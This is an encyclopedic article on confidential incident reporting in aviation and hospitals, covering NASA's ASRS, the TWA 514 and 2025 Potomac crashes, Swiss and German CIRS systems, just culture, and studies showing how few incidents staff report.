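# Critical incident reporting systems in aviation, hospitals and AI

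## How aviation built a confidential reporting system

A critical incident reporting system lets people who do hazardous work report their own errors and near misses, with some protection from punishment, so that others can learn from them before an accident happens. The best-known example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976 with money from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Hospitals began to copy the model in the 1990s, and several authors have since proposed it for artificial intelligence. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer cites aviation as an example of what he calls a positive error culture, in which an organisation brings errors into the open and learns from them.

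A critical incident is an event that harmed someone or could have, and from which others can learn. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Usage varies. Georgetown University reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization counts any occurrence short of an accident that affected safety or could have, while some risk researchers reserve the term for events that would have ended worse without luck.

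Reporting is anonymous when nobody, including the people who run the system, knows who sent the report. It is confidential when those people know the sender, can ask questions, and then remove the sender's identity from the report. It is non-punitive when the authorities waive some or all penalties for the reported error, under stated conditions. An employee who puts an unsigned note in a suggestion box has no such protection if the boss recognises the handwriting.

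The phrase "critical incident" comes from the US Army Air Forces' aviation psychology programme, which John C. Flanagan directed during the Second World War. His staff asked airmen for specific episodes in which someone's conduct had helped or hindered a mission, instead of general opinions about what makes a good pilot or officer. Flanagan set out the method in 1954 as the "critical incident technique". Safety reporting kept the focus on specific episodes described by people who were there, but mostly left out successes.

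Aviation took a long time to build a national system on this idea. Witnesses at the 1958 hearings on creating the FAA had already said one was needed. In 1966 Bobbie R. Allen, a senior US air safety official, told a seminar in Madrid that fear of litigation, regulation and punishment kept incident information away from the people who could use it.

### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines Flight 514, a Boeing 727 bound for Washington, flew into Mount Weather in Virginia, about 25 nautical miles from Dulles airport. All 92 people on board died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the error in *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975). A controller had cleared the flight for its approach when it was 44 miles out, on a route without clearly defined minimum altitudes.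 The crew took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet, a minimum that applied only to a later part of the approach. The aircraft hit the mountain in cloud at about 1,670 feet.

The NTSB found that the captain should have seen from the approach chart that 1,800 feet was unsafe. But it concluded that the decision to descend resulted from unclear air traffic procedures, which had left pilots and controllers with different ideas of who was responsible for what. The FAA had known for several years that pilots and controllers were misunderstanding the terminology.

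Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped the mountain, according to NASA's *ASRS*, a paper on the case for confidential reporting. The crew reported the error to their company's new internal programme, and United warned all its pilots, but no channel existed for passing the warning to TWA's pilots. Accounts differ on how the United crew survived. NASA describes a night approach and an error that the pilots discovered only after landing, whereas *Early Warning*, a paper on the development of confidential reporting, says they saw the mountain in good weather.

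*The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) recounts that after the crash the NTSB recommended a national incident reporting system, and the FAA had its own programme running by May 1975. But pilots who reported breaking a rule would be confessing to the agency that could suspend their certificates. The FAA soon concluded that its enforcement role would keep people from trusting the programme, and it asked NASA to take over. NASA had no power to punish anyone, and its researchers wanted the data on human error. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and ASRS opened on 15 April 1976. Representatives of the aviation community sat on an advisory committee from the start and promoted the system to their unions and members.

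### What happens to a report

Suppose a pilot descends below an assigned altitude and notices in time. The pilot describes the event on a paper or online form, which has an identification strip at the top for their name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, staff then stamp the report with its date of receipt, and two analysts screen it within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics.

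The promise of confidentiality does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA forwards reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names still on them. Analysts sort the remaining reports into broad categories and combine those that describe the same event. They choose some for detailed analysis and may telephone the reporter to clarify details. Being able to call is the practical advantage of confidential reporting over anonymous reporting, because an analyst can ask, for example, why a pilot misread an instruction.

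NASA then returns the identification strip to the reporter as proof of filing and keeps no copy. Analysts remove other identifying details, code the account in a standard vocabulary, check the coding and enter the record in a public database. Finally, they destroy the original. A confidential report is therefore anonymous by the time anyone outside the program can read it. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets the rules, there has never been a breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

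If a report describes a hazard, the analysts also send an alert, with names removed, to whoever has the authority to fix it. In 2023 they alerted Los Angeles International Airport to confusing taxiway markings. The airport replied that its markings met the standards but were hard to see in bad weather, and that it would enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge. Another alert that year led the FAA to find a discrepancy between two of its charts.

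By April 2026 ASRS had received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That is about one alert per 280 reports. *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, which covers the first quarter of operation, records 130 alert bulletins from 1,464 reports, or about one per 11. Monthly intake has since grown from about 400 reports to generally more than 10,000, but alerts have not increased at the same rate, probably in part because many reports repeat known hazards or describe a slip that no airport or manufacturer could correct. Most reports can influence safety only through the database, NASA's research studies and its monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*.

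### The penalty waiver

Pilots have a second reason to file besides public spirit. The FAA may not use an ASRS report as evidence in an enforcement action, but it may learn of the same violation elsewhere, for instance from a controller. In that case the reporter can produce the returned strip. The FAA then imposes neither a civil penalty nor a certificate suspension, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
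- it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the person lacks the qualifications or competence to hold the certificate;
- no FAA enforcement action has found the person in violation of the aviation statute or regulations in the five years before the event;
- the person proves that he or she sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known of it.

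The waiver removes the punishment, but the FAA may still record a finding of violation, which can rule out a second waiver for the next five years. The waiver does not cover accidents. It applies only to events in which the harm has not yet happened, where the public has most to gain from candour and least reason to demand a penalty.

ASRS has no power to order a repair, change a procedure or ground an aircraft. Connell, writing from within NASA in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, says the system does not monitor or demand corrective action. This is deliberate, because a body that pressed airlines and regulators to act would become a party to their disputes, and even a subtle appearance of bias could make people less willing to report. Charles Billings, one of the system's founders, argued that those who would bear the costs of a change should decide on it.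 Because ASRS stays neutral, a correct warning can reach the right office and have no effect.

### Evidence of benefit

NASA credits ASRS with contributing to several changes that are now routine for pilots. Around 1979 its reports helped shape crew resource management, the training that teaches crews to share information and question one another. They also contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars non-essential talk during critical phases of flight, and to the early development of the collision-avoidance system that airliners carry. These claims come from the programme's own anniversary newsletter, and each change also had other influences. NASA acknowledges in the same newsletter that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable".

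The number of reports cannot show whether errors are becoming more common, because people choose whether to file. A rise in reports of runway errors may reflect more errors or more willingness to admit them. NASA warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of events, although people sometimes treat them as one. Nobody knows the system's capture rate, the share of incidents that reach it. The database can still provide a minimum count. If 300 pilots report the same kind of error at different times, it happened at least 300 times.

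One study comes closer to a test, though it examined airlines rather than ASRS. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used US airline data from 1990 to 2007 and a statistical model that compares each airline with its own record over time. Airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses without a clear warning of serious danger.

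Only a reporting system is likely to reveal quiet near misses. An engine fire gets attention anyway, but a flight that lands normally after a misread clearance looks like any other. In The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), Madsen said that airlines heed near misses more than any other industry does, but that the ones that seem benign may still be going unnoticed.

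### The collision near Washington in January 2025

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet that PSA Airlines was flying for American Airlines collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The collision happened at about 278 feet, while the jet was circling to land on runway 33 and the helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path down the river. A helicopter at 200 feet over the eastern shore would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glide path to that runway, and the gap would be smaller if the helicopter were farther out over the water.

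In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Homendy (2026) described to Congress the last two minutes before the collision. The helicopter's instructor pilot twice told the tower that he had the jet in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye. The controller, who was handling both helicopters and airliners, agreed both times. He also told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but a brief radio transmission from the helicopter blocked that instruction.

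In 1974 the warning had stayed inside one company, but this time there were warnings in at least five systems, some of them open to the public. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) counted the earlier close calls on record near the airport. Its figures are for encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes, except for the 30 records in the FAA's near-midair-collision database, which cover aircraft of any type. Of the 60 aircraft in those records, the database identifies 29 as aeroplanes and 5 as helicopters, and does not identify the other 26.

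| System | Who reports | Period searched | Close calls near the airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), run by airlines | Pilots | Feb 2020 – Oct 2024 | 85 |
| Air Traffic Safety Action Program, run by the FAA | Controllers, voluntarily | Jan 2011 – Aug 2023 | 26 |
| Mandatory occurrence reports to the FAA | Controllers | Mar 2013 – Mar 2024 | 90 |
| FAA near-midair-collision database | Pilots and controllers | Jan 1987 – Mar 2021 | 30 (any aircraft) |
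| ASRS | Anyone in aviation | 1988 – 2024 | 33 |
| Army near-miss log | Army personnel | Oct 2019 – Feb 2025 | 0 |

The same event may appear in more than one row. The content of the reports is more informative than the totals. ASRS reporters had described helicopters above their prescribed altitude, conflicts on the approach to runway 33, and the strain on one controller handling helicopters and airliners at once, all of which played a part in the collision. In April 2024 an airline pilot reported passing about 300 feet above a helicopter without any warning from the tower, and suggested better separation between the river approach and the helicopter traffic.

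Radar data give some idea of how much the reports missed. Between October 2021 and December 2024, commercial aeroplanes and helicopters came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other 85 times, about twice a month. Airline pilots reported regularly, filing about three ASAP reports every two months. The two counts do not match event by event, and some of the radar encounters were lawful passes in which a pilot was keeping clear by eye.

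Military aircraft made 79 per cent of the helicopter flights on the routes near the airport in the 13 months to January 2025, yet the Army's log contained no near miss there. Personnel could report incidents anonymously, but the Army offered them no immunity for doing so. Many helicopter crews may also not have known that they had come close to another aircraft. When a helicopter set off an airliner's collision alarm, there was no established process for telling the helicopter's operator. One operator that did learn of its involvement in such events changed its procedures.

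Those who did hold the data analyzed it in ways that hid the problem. The FAA's routine analyses pooled all traffic at each airport, and Reagan seemed unremarkable, ranking 114th of 257 airports for the rate of collision-avoidance commands in the cockpit. But the equipment suppresses those commands below 900 feet during descent, to avoid false alarms, and the helicopters flew below that height. An automated FAA system flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers focused largely on whether anyone had broken a rule, and classed none of the encounters as a near midair collision. PSA had no access to the radar data. ASRS held fewer than one relevant report a year, so only someone looking for the pattern would have seen it clearly.

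Fear also contributed, even though the FAA had a non-punitive programme for controllers. The NTSB found that managers in the FAA's air traffic organisation did not consistently practise a just culture, which spares people punishment for honest errors but not for reckless or intentional acts. Some staff feared retaliation for raising safety concerns. A former quality-control specialist at the tower said managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility "look bad".

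Better analysis might have alerted the FAA to the danger sooner, but some of its own controllers had already identified it. After a near collision between a military helicopter and a regional jet in 2013, in the same area as the later accident, controllers at the tower formed a working group and proposed moving or removing the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport. They repeated the proposal in later years, and members recalled getting no explanation of why their superiors did not adopt it. They also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused, saying that hotspots were for ground movements. The NTSB's finding of probable cause included the placement of the route, the failure to review it regularly and the failure to act on such recommendations. On 14 March 2025, about six weeks after the collision, the FAA took that stretch of Route 4 off its charts.

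## How hospitals adopted the model and what they changed

Anaesthetists brought incident reporting into hospitals, starting with Flanagan's interview method. For *Preventable Anesthesia Mishaps* (1978), the Boston engineer Jeffrey Cooper and his colleagues held 47 interviews with anaesthetists at one teaching hospital and collected accounts of 359 preventable incidents. Human error played a part in 82 per cent of them, and outright equipment failure accounted for 14 per cent. Breathing circuits disconnected, gas flows were changed by accident, and people picked up the wrong syringe. Poorly designed equipment had contributed to many of the human errors, so telling anaesthetists to be more careful would not have addressed all the causes.

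Anaesthesia was a natural place to begin. *Berichtssysteme in Spitälern* (Gächter and Vokinger, 2020), a legal opinion for the Swiss Federal Office of Public Health, notes that anaesthetists and intensive care doctors routinely give powerful, fast-acting drugs. A wrong drug or dose can therefore have immediate consequences.

The Australian Incident Monitoring Study, which began in the late 1980s, used anonymous forms instead of interviews. It had collected more than 2,000 reports by the time *The anaesthesia critical incident reporting system* (Staender, Davies and colleagues, 1997) described its results. About 80 per cent of the cases involved some human error, much as in Boston, but "system failure" seemed to make up most of the contributing factors.

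Staender's group, with members from Basel, Calgary and NASA, put an anonymous reporting form on the internet in the mid-1990s. They called it the Critical Incident Reporting System (CIRS), a name that hospitals in Switzerland, Germany and Austria still use. The first 60 cases were consistent with the earlier studies and pointed to poor communication in the operating theatre. The group could not yet tell whether anyone had learned from the reports.

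Hospital incident reporting had been a specialists' project, but it became national policy after *To Err Is Human* (1999), in which the US Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year. The report recommended mandatory reporting of deaths and serious injuries, and voluntary reporting of less serious events. It also influenced policy well beyond the United States. Denmark's health board had raised the need for a reporting system in 1997, but the idea got no support until the American report came out, according to Reed, Arnal and colleagues in *National critical incident reporting systems relevant to anaesthesia*.

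In March 2000, Barach and Small's *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps* set out what medicine could learn from 12 reporting systems in aviation, space flight, nuclear power and heavy industry. Ten were confidential and two were anonymous. Barach and Small concluded that reporting works best when reporters have as much immunity as is practical, independent experts from the same profession analyse the reports, and feedback comes quickly. They also wanted reporting to be easy and leaders to keep supporting it.

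Anonymous reporting rules out follow-up questions and can leave analysts with unreliable reports, and critics see a conflict with professional accountability. Some who doubted anonymity still thought a new system might need it until staff trusted the system and saw practical results. Many hospital systems began with anonymous reporting and kept it.

In Switzerland, the Basel form grew into a national system for anaesthesia. In the early 2000s, the Swiss Medical Association (FMH) helped to develop CIRSmedical, a version for all specialties (Gerber, Kraft and Bosshard, *Berichts- und Lernsysteme*, 2024). German and Austrian doctors adopted it too. In 2006 the Swiss Patient Safety Foundation opened CIRRNET, a network to which hospitals can forward reports from their local systems. CIRRNET's staff can spot a rare mix-up that has happened in several hospitals and publish a warning, even if each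 hospital saw it only once and took it for bad luck.

Hospital error reporting in Germany began with voluntary projects and later became a legal duty. The quality management directive of the Federal Joint Committee, which sets the rules for care under statutory health insurance, requires every hospital to run an internal error reporting system. Reporting is voluntary for staff, who should be able to report anonymously and without sanctions. Hospitals can also choose to join a wider network.

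### What happens to a hospital report

A nurse who picks up a vial of the wrong drug because two labels look alike, and notices before injecting it, could report this on a CIRS form. A typical form, as Gächter and Vokinger describe it, asks for the reporter's role, whether they caused or observed the event, whether the patient was harmed, and what happened in detail. The German anaesthetists' version combines tick boxes with free text and has only one compulsory field, the nature of the incident.

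The person in charge of the CIRS then judges how urgent the report is, removes details that could identify anyone, and checks whether it should also go elsewhere, such as to the medicines regulator. If the patient suffered harm that could lead to a liability claim, the report should leave the CIRS and go through the hospital's ordinary channels.

For the most important cases, Gerber and colleagues recommend a team with clinical knowledge and training in human factors, the study of how working conditions affect what people do. The team interviews staff, reads documents and may visit the ward. It could respond to the look-alike vials with a notice telling nurses to read labels carefully, which costs little but relies on nurses remembering it. Having a second person check each vial would be somewhat more effective. Changing the packaging, or using a device that blocks the wrong drug, would be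 more effective still because it does not depend on a tired nurse's attention. The hospital should later check whether the change has lasted and works, although researchers have not settled how to do this.

German anaesthetists can also learn from other hospitals' cases. Their professional associations anonymise reports, ask specialists to comment on them, and then publish them on two open websites. Reed and colleagues found that hospitals paid between €12 and €510 a month for the service, depending on the number of doctors and the depth of analysis. At least one employee had to attend a day's training first. The starter kit contained ready-made letters to the medical and nursing directors, encouraging reports and ruling out sanctions.

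### How the design differs from aviation's

| | ASRS | Swiss hospital CIRS | German hospital CIRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who collects reports? | NASA, which does not employ or license the reporters | Usually the hospital, which can forward them to CIRRNET | Usually the hospital; CIRSmedical.de also takes reports directly |
| Can analysts question the reporter? | Yes, until they return the identification strip | Usually not | Usually not |
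| What legal protection does the reporter have? | The FAA may not use the report for enforcement, and waives some penalties | No specific federal protection as of June 2025 | Since 2013, courts may not use the report against the reporter, except in serious criminal cases |
| Who must act? | Whoever has authority over the hazard; ASRS cannot compel them | The hospital | The hospital |

Hospital staff usually report to their own employer, which can dismiss them. The FAA solved a similar problem by handing its programme to NASA, but most hospitals have no comparable outside body, so they rely on anonymity to protect reporters instead. Anonymity offers weak protection in a small hospital, or when the incident is so unusual that colleagues can guess who was involved. Gächter and Vokinger add that the growing number of databases makes it easier to identify people by combining records. Gerber and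 colleagues advise hospitals to send reports to an independent office instead of the reporter's superiors.

If a nurse anonymously reports only "wrong vial, noticed in time", nobody can ask the nurse whether the labels, the lighting or an interruption caused the mistake. Spain's anaesthesia system partly addressed this problem by giving each report a number that the reporter could use to get feedback.

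Hospitals have one advantage over ASRS, which can only alert others: they can act on some reports themselves. A hospital that receives a report about its own medicine cupboard can rearrange the cupboard the same day. It has much less influence over a manufacturer's packaging or a national shortage of nurses. CIRRNET can warn other hospitals about such problems, but warnings alone don't fix them.

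Aviation and hospital reporting systems exclude harmful events for different reasons. ASRS can exclude accidents because the NTSB investigates them. Swiss hospitals limit CIRS to near misses because the law does not protect reports, and there is usually no equivalent of the NTSB to investigate when a patient is injured. England and Norway have moved closer to the aviation model by creating national bodies that investigate serious patient safety events and look for lessons across the health system.

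### Gigerenzer's argument

Gigerenzer argues in *Risk Savvy* (2014) that the deeper difference between airlines and hospitals is how they treat errors, and he links risk aversion to the fear of making them. In an interview about the book for *strategy+business*, titled *Risky Business*, he gave three signs of a negative error culture: leaders pretend that errors never occur, hide those that do, and look for someone to blame when hiding fails.

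In *Decision-making, views on risk and error culture*, Gigerenzer (2018) argues that a culture of blame leads to defensive decisions, in which people choose the option that protects them over the one they think best. A manager might hire a famous supplier although a local firm would be cheaper and better, because nobody will blame the manager if the famous supplier fails. Gigerenzer estimated from people's own accounts that between a third and a half of decisions in several large international companies were defensive, and he suspects the real figure is higher.

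He credits airlines' positive error culture with bringing crashes close to zero, and names checklists and critical incident reports as its main tools. He contrasts this with medicine, recalling a meeting at which Lufthansa's head of safety told the head of a clinic that with the clinic's error culture, "we would crash a plane every day".

The remark comes from an airline's own safety officer and compares two very different kinds of work. Airliners also became safer through better engines, radar, simulators and automatic warnings, and the effect of reporting is hard to separate from these other causes. For example, the crash of TWA Flight 514 led to the national reporting system, but within weeks of the crash the FAA also ordered airlines to install equipment that warns pilots when they are flying too close to the ground. Both could have contributed to any later fall in such crashes.

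Pilots also have a personal stake that doctors lack, since a pilot who flies into a mountain dies with the passengers. And a crash is impossible to hide, whereas the death of a seriously ill patient may look like the result of the illness. Airlines might therefore take errors more seriously than hospitals even if both used the same reporting forms.

Checklists and incident reports also serve different purposes. Gigerenzer says that a five-point hygiene checklist could prevent two thirds of the estimated 29,000 deaths a year from catheter infections in the United States, and that only a few hospitals had adopted such checklists. If so, the other hospitals needed to act on a hazard they already knew about, rather than discover it through another incident report.

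His claim about fear has better support in aviation's record, including the FAA's short-lived first programme and the Army's empty near-miss log. But if managers at Reagan National's tower discouraged reports, as a former specialist there said, a negative error culture can exist in aviation too. His argument is a better explanation of why people hide errors than of why flying is so safe.

### From "no blame" to just culture

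If fear keeps staff from reporting errors, the simplest remedy is to promise that nobody will be blamed. Reed and colleagues still recommended a "no blame" safety culture in their European survey. But few patients would accept a promise without exceptions, because it would also cover a surgeon who operates drunk.

The British psychologist James Reason argued for a just culture in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). One of his tests for telling honest errors from unacceptable conduct is to imagine someone else with the same training in the same situation. If that person might well have made the same error, punishing the one who made it will not prevent the next error.

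David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, brought the idea into US hospitals with *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (2001). In the version that many hospitals now use, a manager consoles someone who made a slip, coaches someone who took a risk without appreciating it, and disciplines someone who knowingly took a serious and unjustified risk. If a nurse skips a barcode scan because the scanner keeps failing and everyone else skips scans too, the manager would normally coach the nurse, and the hospital should fix the scanner.

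Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, objects that this makes the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct look clearer than it is. In *Just Culture* (2007) he asks who gets to draw it. Usually a manager or prosecutor draws it after the event, knowing that the patient died, and a risk that seemed ordinary at the time can then look reckless. Dekker later argued for a restorative approach based on asking who was hurt, what they need, and who should meet that need.

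Dekker's objection applies most strongly to Marx's scheme, because the choice between coaching and discipline depends on what someone was thinking at the time. Reason's test avoids some of that guesswork. But if an entire ward has stopped checking labels, no one there would be blamed under the test, since anyone on the ward might have made the same mistake, though that result does at least draw attention to the ward as a whole.

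The Federal Quality Commission (EQK), which advises the Swiss government on the quality of care, defines just culture much as Reason and Marx do in *Förderung der Just Culture im Schweizer Gesundheitswesen* (2025). By this definition, the response to an error should depend on the kind of behaviour involved, not on how severe the result was. Even aviation does not fully follow this principle, since the FAA's penalty waiver excludes accidents.

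### When a report reaches a court

A hospital's promise not to punish a nurse does not bind prosecutors, and criminal liability often depends on the result. Müller (2020), in *Just Culture im Strafrecht*, writes that Swiss courts hardly ever tolerate even very slight negligence, especially when the consequences are serious.

In December 2016, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court considered whether a hospital could stop prosecutors from seeing and using documents meant for its error reporting system. The case made Swiss hospitals more aware that such documents could be used in legal proceedings, and the judgment unsettled the people who ran the reporting systems. Ruth Humbel, a member of the lower house of parliament, argued that two of the court's rulings now allowed judges to use critical incident reporting systems (CIRS) in liability cases. In 2018 she proposed a law to keep reports written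 for learning out of court.

The government opposed her motion. It wanted people to report errors but did not want to give health workers complete immunity, particularly in serious cases. The National Council approved the motion unanimously in October 2020. The upper house's health committee also backed it unanimously but insisted in *Lernsysteme in Spitälern zur Vermeidung von Fehlern müssen geschützt werden* (2021) that injured patients must not lose their right to compensation.

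In their legal opinion on that conflict, Gächter and Vokinger had found the rules on access to CIRS data unclear in civil, criminal and public law, and recommended a federal law to block access by all authorities. They argue mainly that patients would lose little, because doctors must record treatment errors in the patient's file, which courts can use, and a properly run CIRS should contain no cases of legally relevant harm. They concede that protection could make it harder to prove a case in rare instances, but consider this acceptable in return for more candid reports. The argument is convincing only if the patient's file is complete, because a patient whose doctor left out the error might have no other way to find evidence of it.

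Parliament's support did not quickly produce a law. In December 2022 the government rejected a just culture principle for all of Swiss law and preferred separate rules for each sector, as Frick records in the chronicle *Année politique suisse*. The medical association complained in *CIRS* (2024) that it had been asking for protection since 2001. In June 2025 the EQK was still urging the federal authorities to create this protection. Meanwhile, federal rules require anyone providing care under compulsory health insurance to have a suitable internal reporting system. Swiss hospitals must therefore collect reports but cannot promise staff that prosecutors will never read them.

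Germany has given reporters more certainty. Its Patients' Rights Act of 2013 prohibits using a report from a hospital's error reporting system against its author in legal proceedings. The law makes an exception for particularly serious crimes with a maximum sentence of more than five years, if investigators have no other reasonable way to establish the facts. Negligent homicide carries a maximum of exactly five years, so the exception does not cover it. But the law protects only the reporter, not colleagues mentioned in the report. Gächter and Vokinger fear that graded protection of this kind still discourages reports in the most critical cases. Under Denmark's simpler law, a report may not expose its author to discipline by the employer, measures by the regulator or criminal penalties.

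In the United States, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects reports that hospitals prepare for registered patient safety organisations. Courts can order disclosure only in narrow circumstances, for example when a judge has privately reviewed the material and found important evidence of a crime that could not reasonably be obtained elsewhere. The act does not protect the patient's medical record or what a nurse tells the police.

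That limit mattered little to most health workers until the prosecution of RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. In December 2017 she went to fetch Versed, a sedative, for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who was about to have a scan. Vaught typed "VE" into an electronic medicine cabinet that listed drugs by their generic names. When Versed did not appear, she used an override and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. She missed several warnings, including one on the vial's cap, and injected the drug. Murphey stopped breathing and died the next day.

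Vaught admitted the error to colleagues as soon as she learned of it. The hospital dismissed her and settled with the family, but did not tell the county medical examiner about the wrong drug. Federal inspectors learned of the case from an anonymous tip in 2018, and prosecutors charged Vaught the following year. In March 2022 a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

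On the homicide charge, the jury decided that Vaught's conduct was not reckless, but still found her guilty of a crime. Lawyers and safety experts can disagree about whether she was reckless, since she overrode one safeguard and missed others. Under Marx's scheme, the jury's finding that she was not reckless would normally point away from punishment. The American Nurses Association warned that the verdict would make nurses less willing to report their mistakes. No law on the confidentiality of reports would have removed the risk of prosecution for Vaught, because prosecutors could rely on her own statements to investigators and on the cabinet's electronic records.

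## What studies of hospital reporting have found

Hospitals promise anonymity, and some legislators keep reports out of court, in the hope that staff will report more of what goes wrong. Reports alone cannot show how well these protections work, because they leave out the incidents that nobody reported. Researchers therefore read patients' records or watch staff at work, and check how many of the incidents they find were also reported.

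### How many incidents staff report

Sari and colleagues reviewed the notes of 1,006 admissions to a large English hospital for *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents in an NHS hospital* (2007). Staff had reported 54 of the 324 incidents found in either the notes or the reporting system. The system covered an even smaller share of the admissions in which patients were harmed, six of 110. The notes were also incomplete, since 21 incidents appeared only in the staff's reports.

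*What are incident reports telling us?* (2015) examined medication errors in two Australian teaching hospitals. Westbrook and colleagues audited patients' records for prescribing errors and watched 180 nurses give drugs. They judged 539 of the prescribing errors likely to cause harm. Staff had noticed about a fifth of these and reported seven. There was no sign that anyone had noticed the other four fifths, so a promise of immunity could not have led staff to report them.

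*Critical airway-related incidents and near misses in anaesthesia* (Pedersen, Nabecker and colleagues, 2024) compared a Bern hospital's CIRS with direct observation. For two months, researchers in the operating theatres asked every anaesthesia team about problems in keeping the patient's airway open, and also checked the electronic records. Of the 101 cases they judged to meet the department's own definition of a critical incident, staff had reported one. The team was already presenting results in 2015, so the observations are older than the publication date suggests.

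The broadest comparisons come from the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), which studied national samples of patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) estimated that hospital staff had reported 14 per cent of harmful events among patients discharged in October 2008. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) found that hospitals had captured 35 per cent of harmful events among patients discharged in October 2018 and missed 49 per cent. The inspectors could not tell whether hospitals had captured the remaining 16 per cent.

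| Study | How researchers looked for incidents | Incidents | Staff reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sari and colleagues | Notes of 1,006 admissions, compared with reports | 324 | 54 (17%) |
| Westbrook and colleagues, prescribing | Records of 3,291 patients | 12,567 | About 0.1% |
| Westbrook and colleagues, giving drugs | Observation of 7,451 doses | 2,043 doses with an error | 0 |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Observation and records of 3,668 procedures | 101 | 1 (1%) |
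| HHS OIG, 2012 | Patients' records, national sample | 293 | 14% |
| HHS OIG, 2025 | Patients' records, national sample | 266 | 35%, including other surveillance |

The 2012 American figure covers only incident reporting systems, while the later one includes every kind of surveillance, so the two figures do not show that staff became more willing to report. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* (2025), hospitals most often found the captured events by reviewing medical records or monitoring patients in real time.

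The other percentages are not directly comparable either. Westbrook's auditors counted nearly four prescribing errors per patient, many of them trivial, and no hospital would want a report on each, while HHS OIG counted only events that harmed someone. But staff sensibly ignoring trivial errors cannot explain the low figure for harmful events in the English hospital, or the seven reports on 539 dangerous prescriptions.

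### Why the number of reports does not measure safety

Suppose hospital A has 1,000 incidents in a year and its staff report 5 per cent of them, or 50. Hospital B is the same size and has 800 incidents, but its staff report 10 per cent, or 80. Hospital B is safer, but its higher number of reports makes it look less safe. If hospital A then runs a campaign that doubles its reporting rate to 10 per cent, it will receive 100 reports the next year although its patients are as safe as before.

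Westbrook and colleagues studied two hospitals and found that the one with more incident reports had the lower rate of errors at audit.

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, compared drug errors in eight nursing teams at two hospitals. She expected the better-led teams to make fewer errors, but they had more on record. An interviewer who did not know the teams' error rates found that members of some teams talked freely about mistakes, while members of others feared the consequences. Edmondson concluded that the better-led teams were probably more willing to reveal their errors. This was an interpretation, since the study covered only eight teams and had no independent count of all their errors, but later research on reporting has often relied on it.

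A large number of reports does not prove that a hospital is safe, either. English regulators have used reporting data to assess hospitals, and Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) tested whether this was justified in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*. They found no significant link between a hospital's reporting rate and its mortality.

The mix of reports can also mislead, because it depends on who files them. In *Critical incidents in a tertiary care clinic for internal medicine* (2013), Scharein and Trendelenburg found that 48 per cent of doctors' reports about drugs at a Basel clinic concerned a wrong prescription, against 21 per cent of nurses' reports. Nurses more often reported wrong doses. Doctors there prescribe drugs and nurses prepare them, so each group mainly reported the part of the work it saw. Nurses file most reports in most hospitals.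 In *Addressing Patient Safety Hazards Using Critical Incident Reporting in Hospitals* (2022), a review by Goekcimen, Schwendimann and colleagues, nurses had filed 84 per cent of the reports in studies that recorded the reporter's profession, and physicians 5 per cent.

### What hospitals did with the reports

A low capture rate would matter less if hospitals acted on the reports they had. Goekcimen and colleagues reviewed 41 studies covering 479,483 reports from 212 hospitals in 17 countries. Only 15 of the studies described any action to prevent a repeat. Hospitals in the other studies may have acted too, since many researchers set out only to classify reports. The reviewers rated 32 of the 118 actions described in detail as strong, meaning that the action depended little on staff remembering to do something. They rated an improved syringe pump as strong and asking a second nurse to check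 the pump's settings as weak.

In *Critical incident reporting over time*, Jäger, Mohr and colleagues (2021) analysed 5,493 incidents from 2013 to 2019 at their own hospital in Basel and followed what happened after each report. The hospital took no action on 46 per cent of the incidents, although staff rated just over half of all incidents as high risk or worse. Lack of training or knowledge contributed to 44 per cent of the incidents, but the most common type of action was trying to improve communication.

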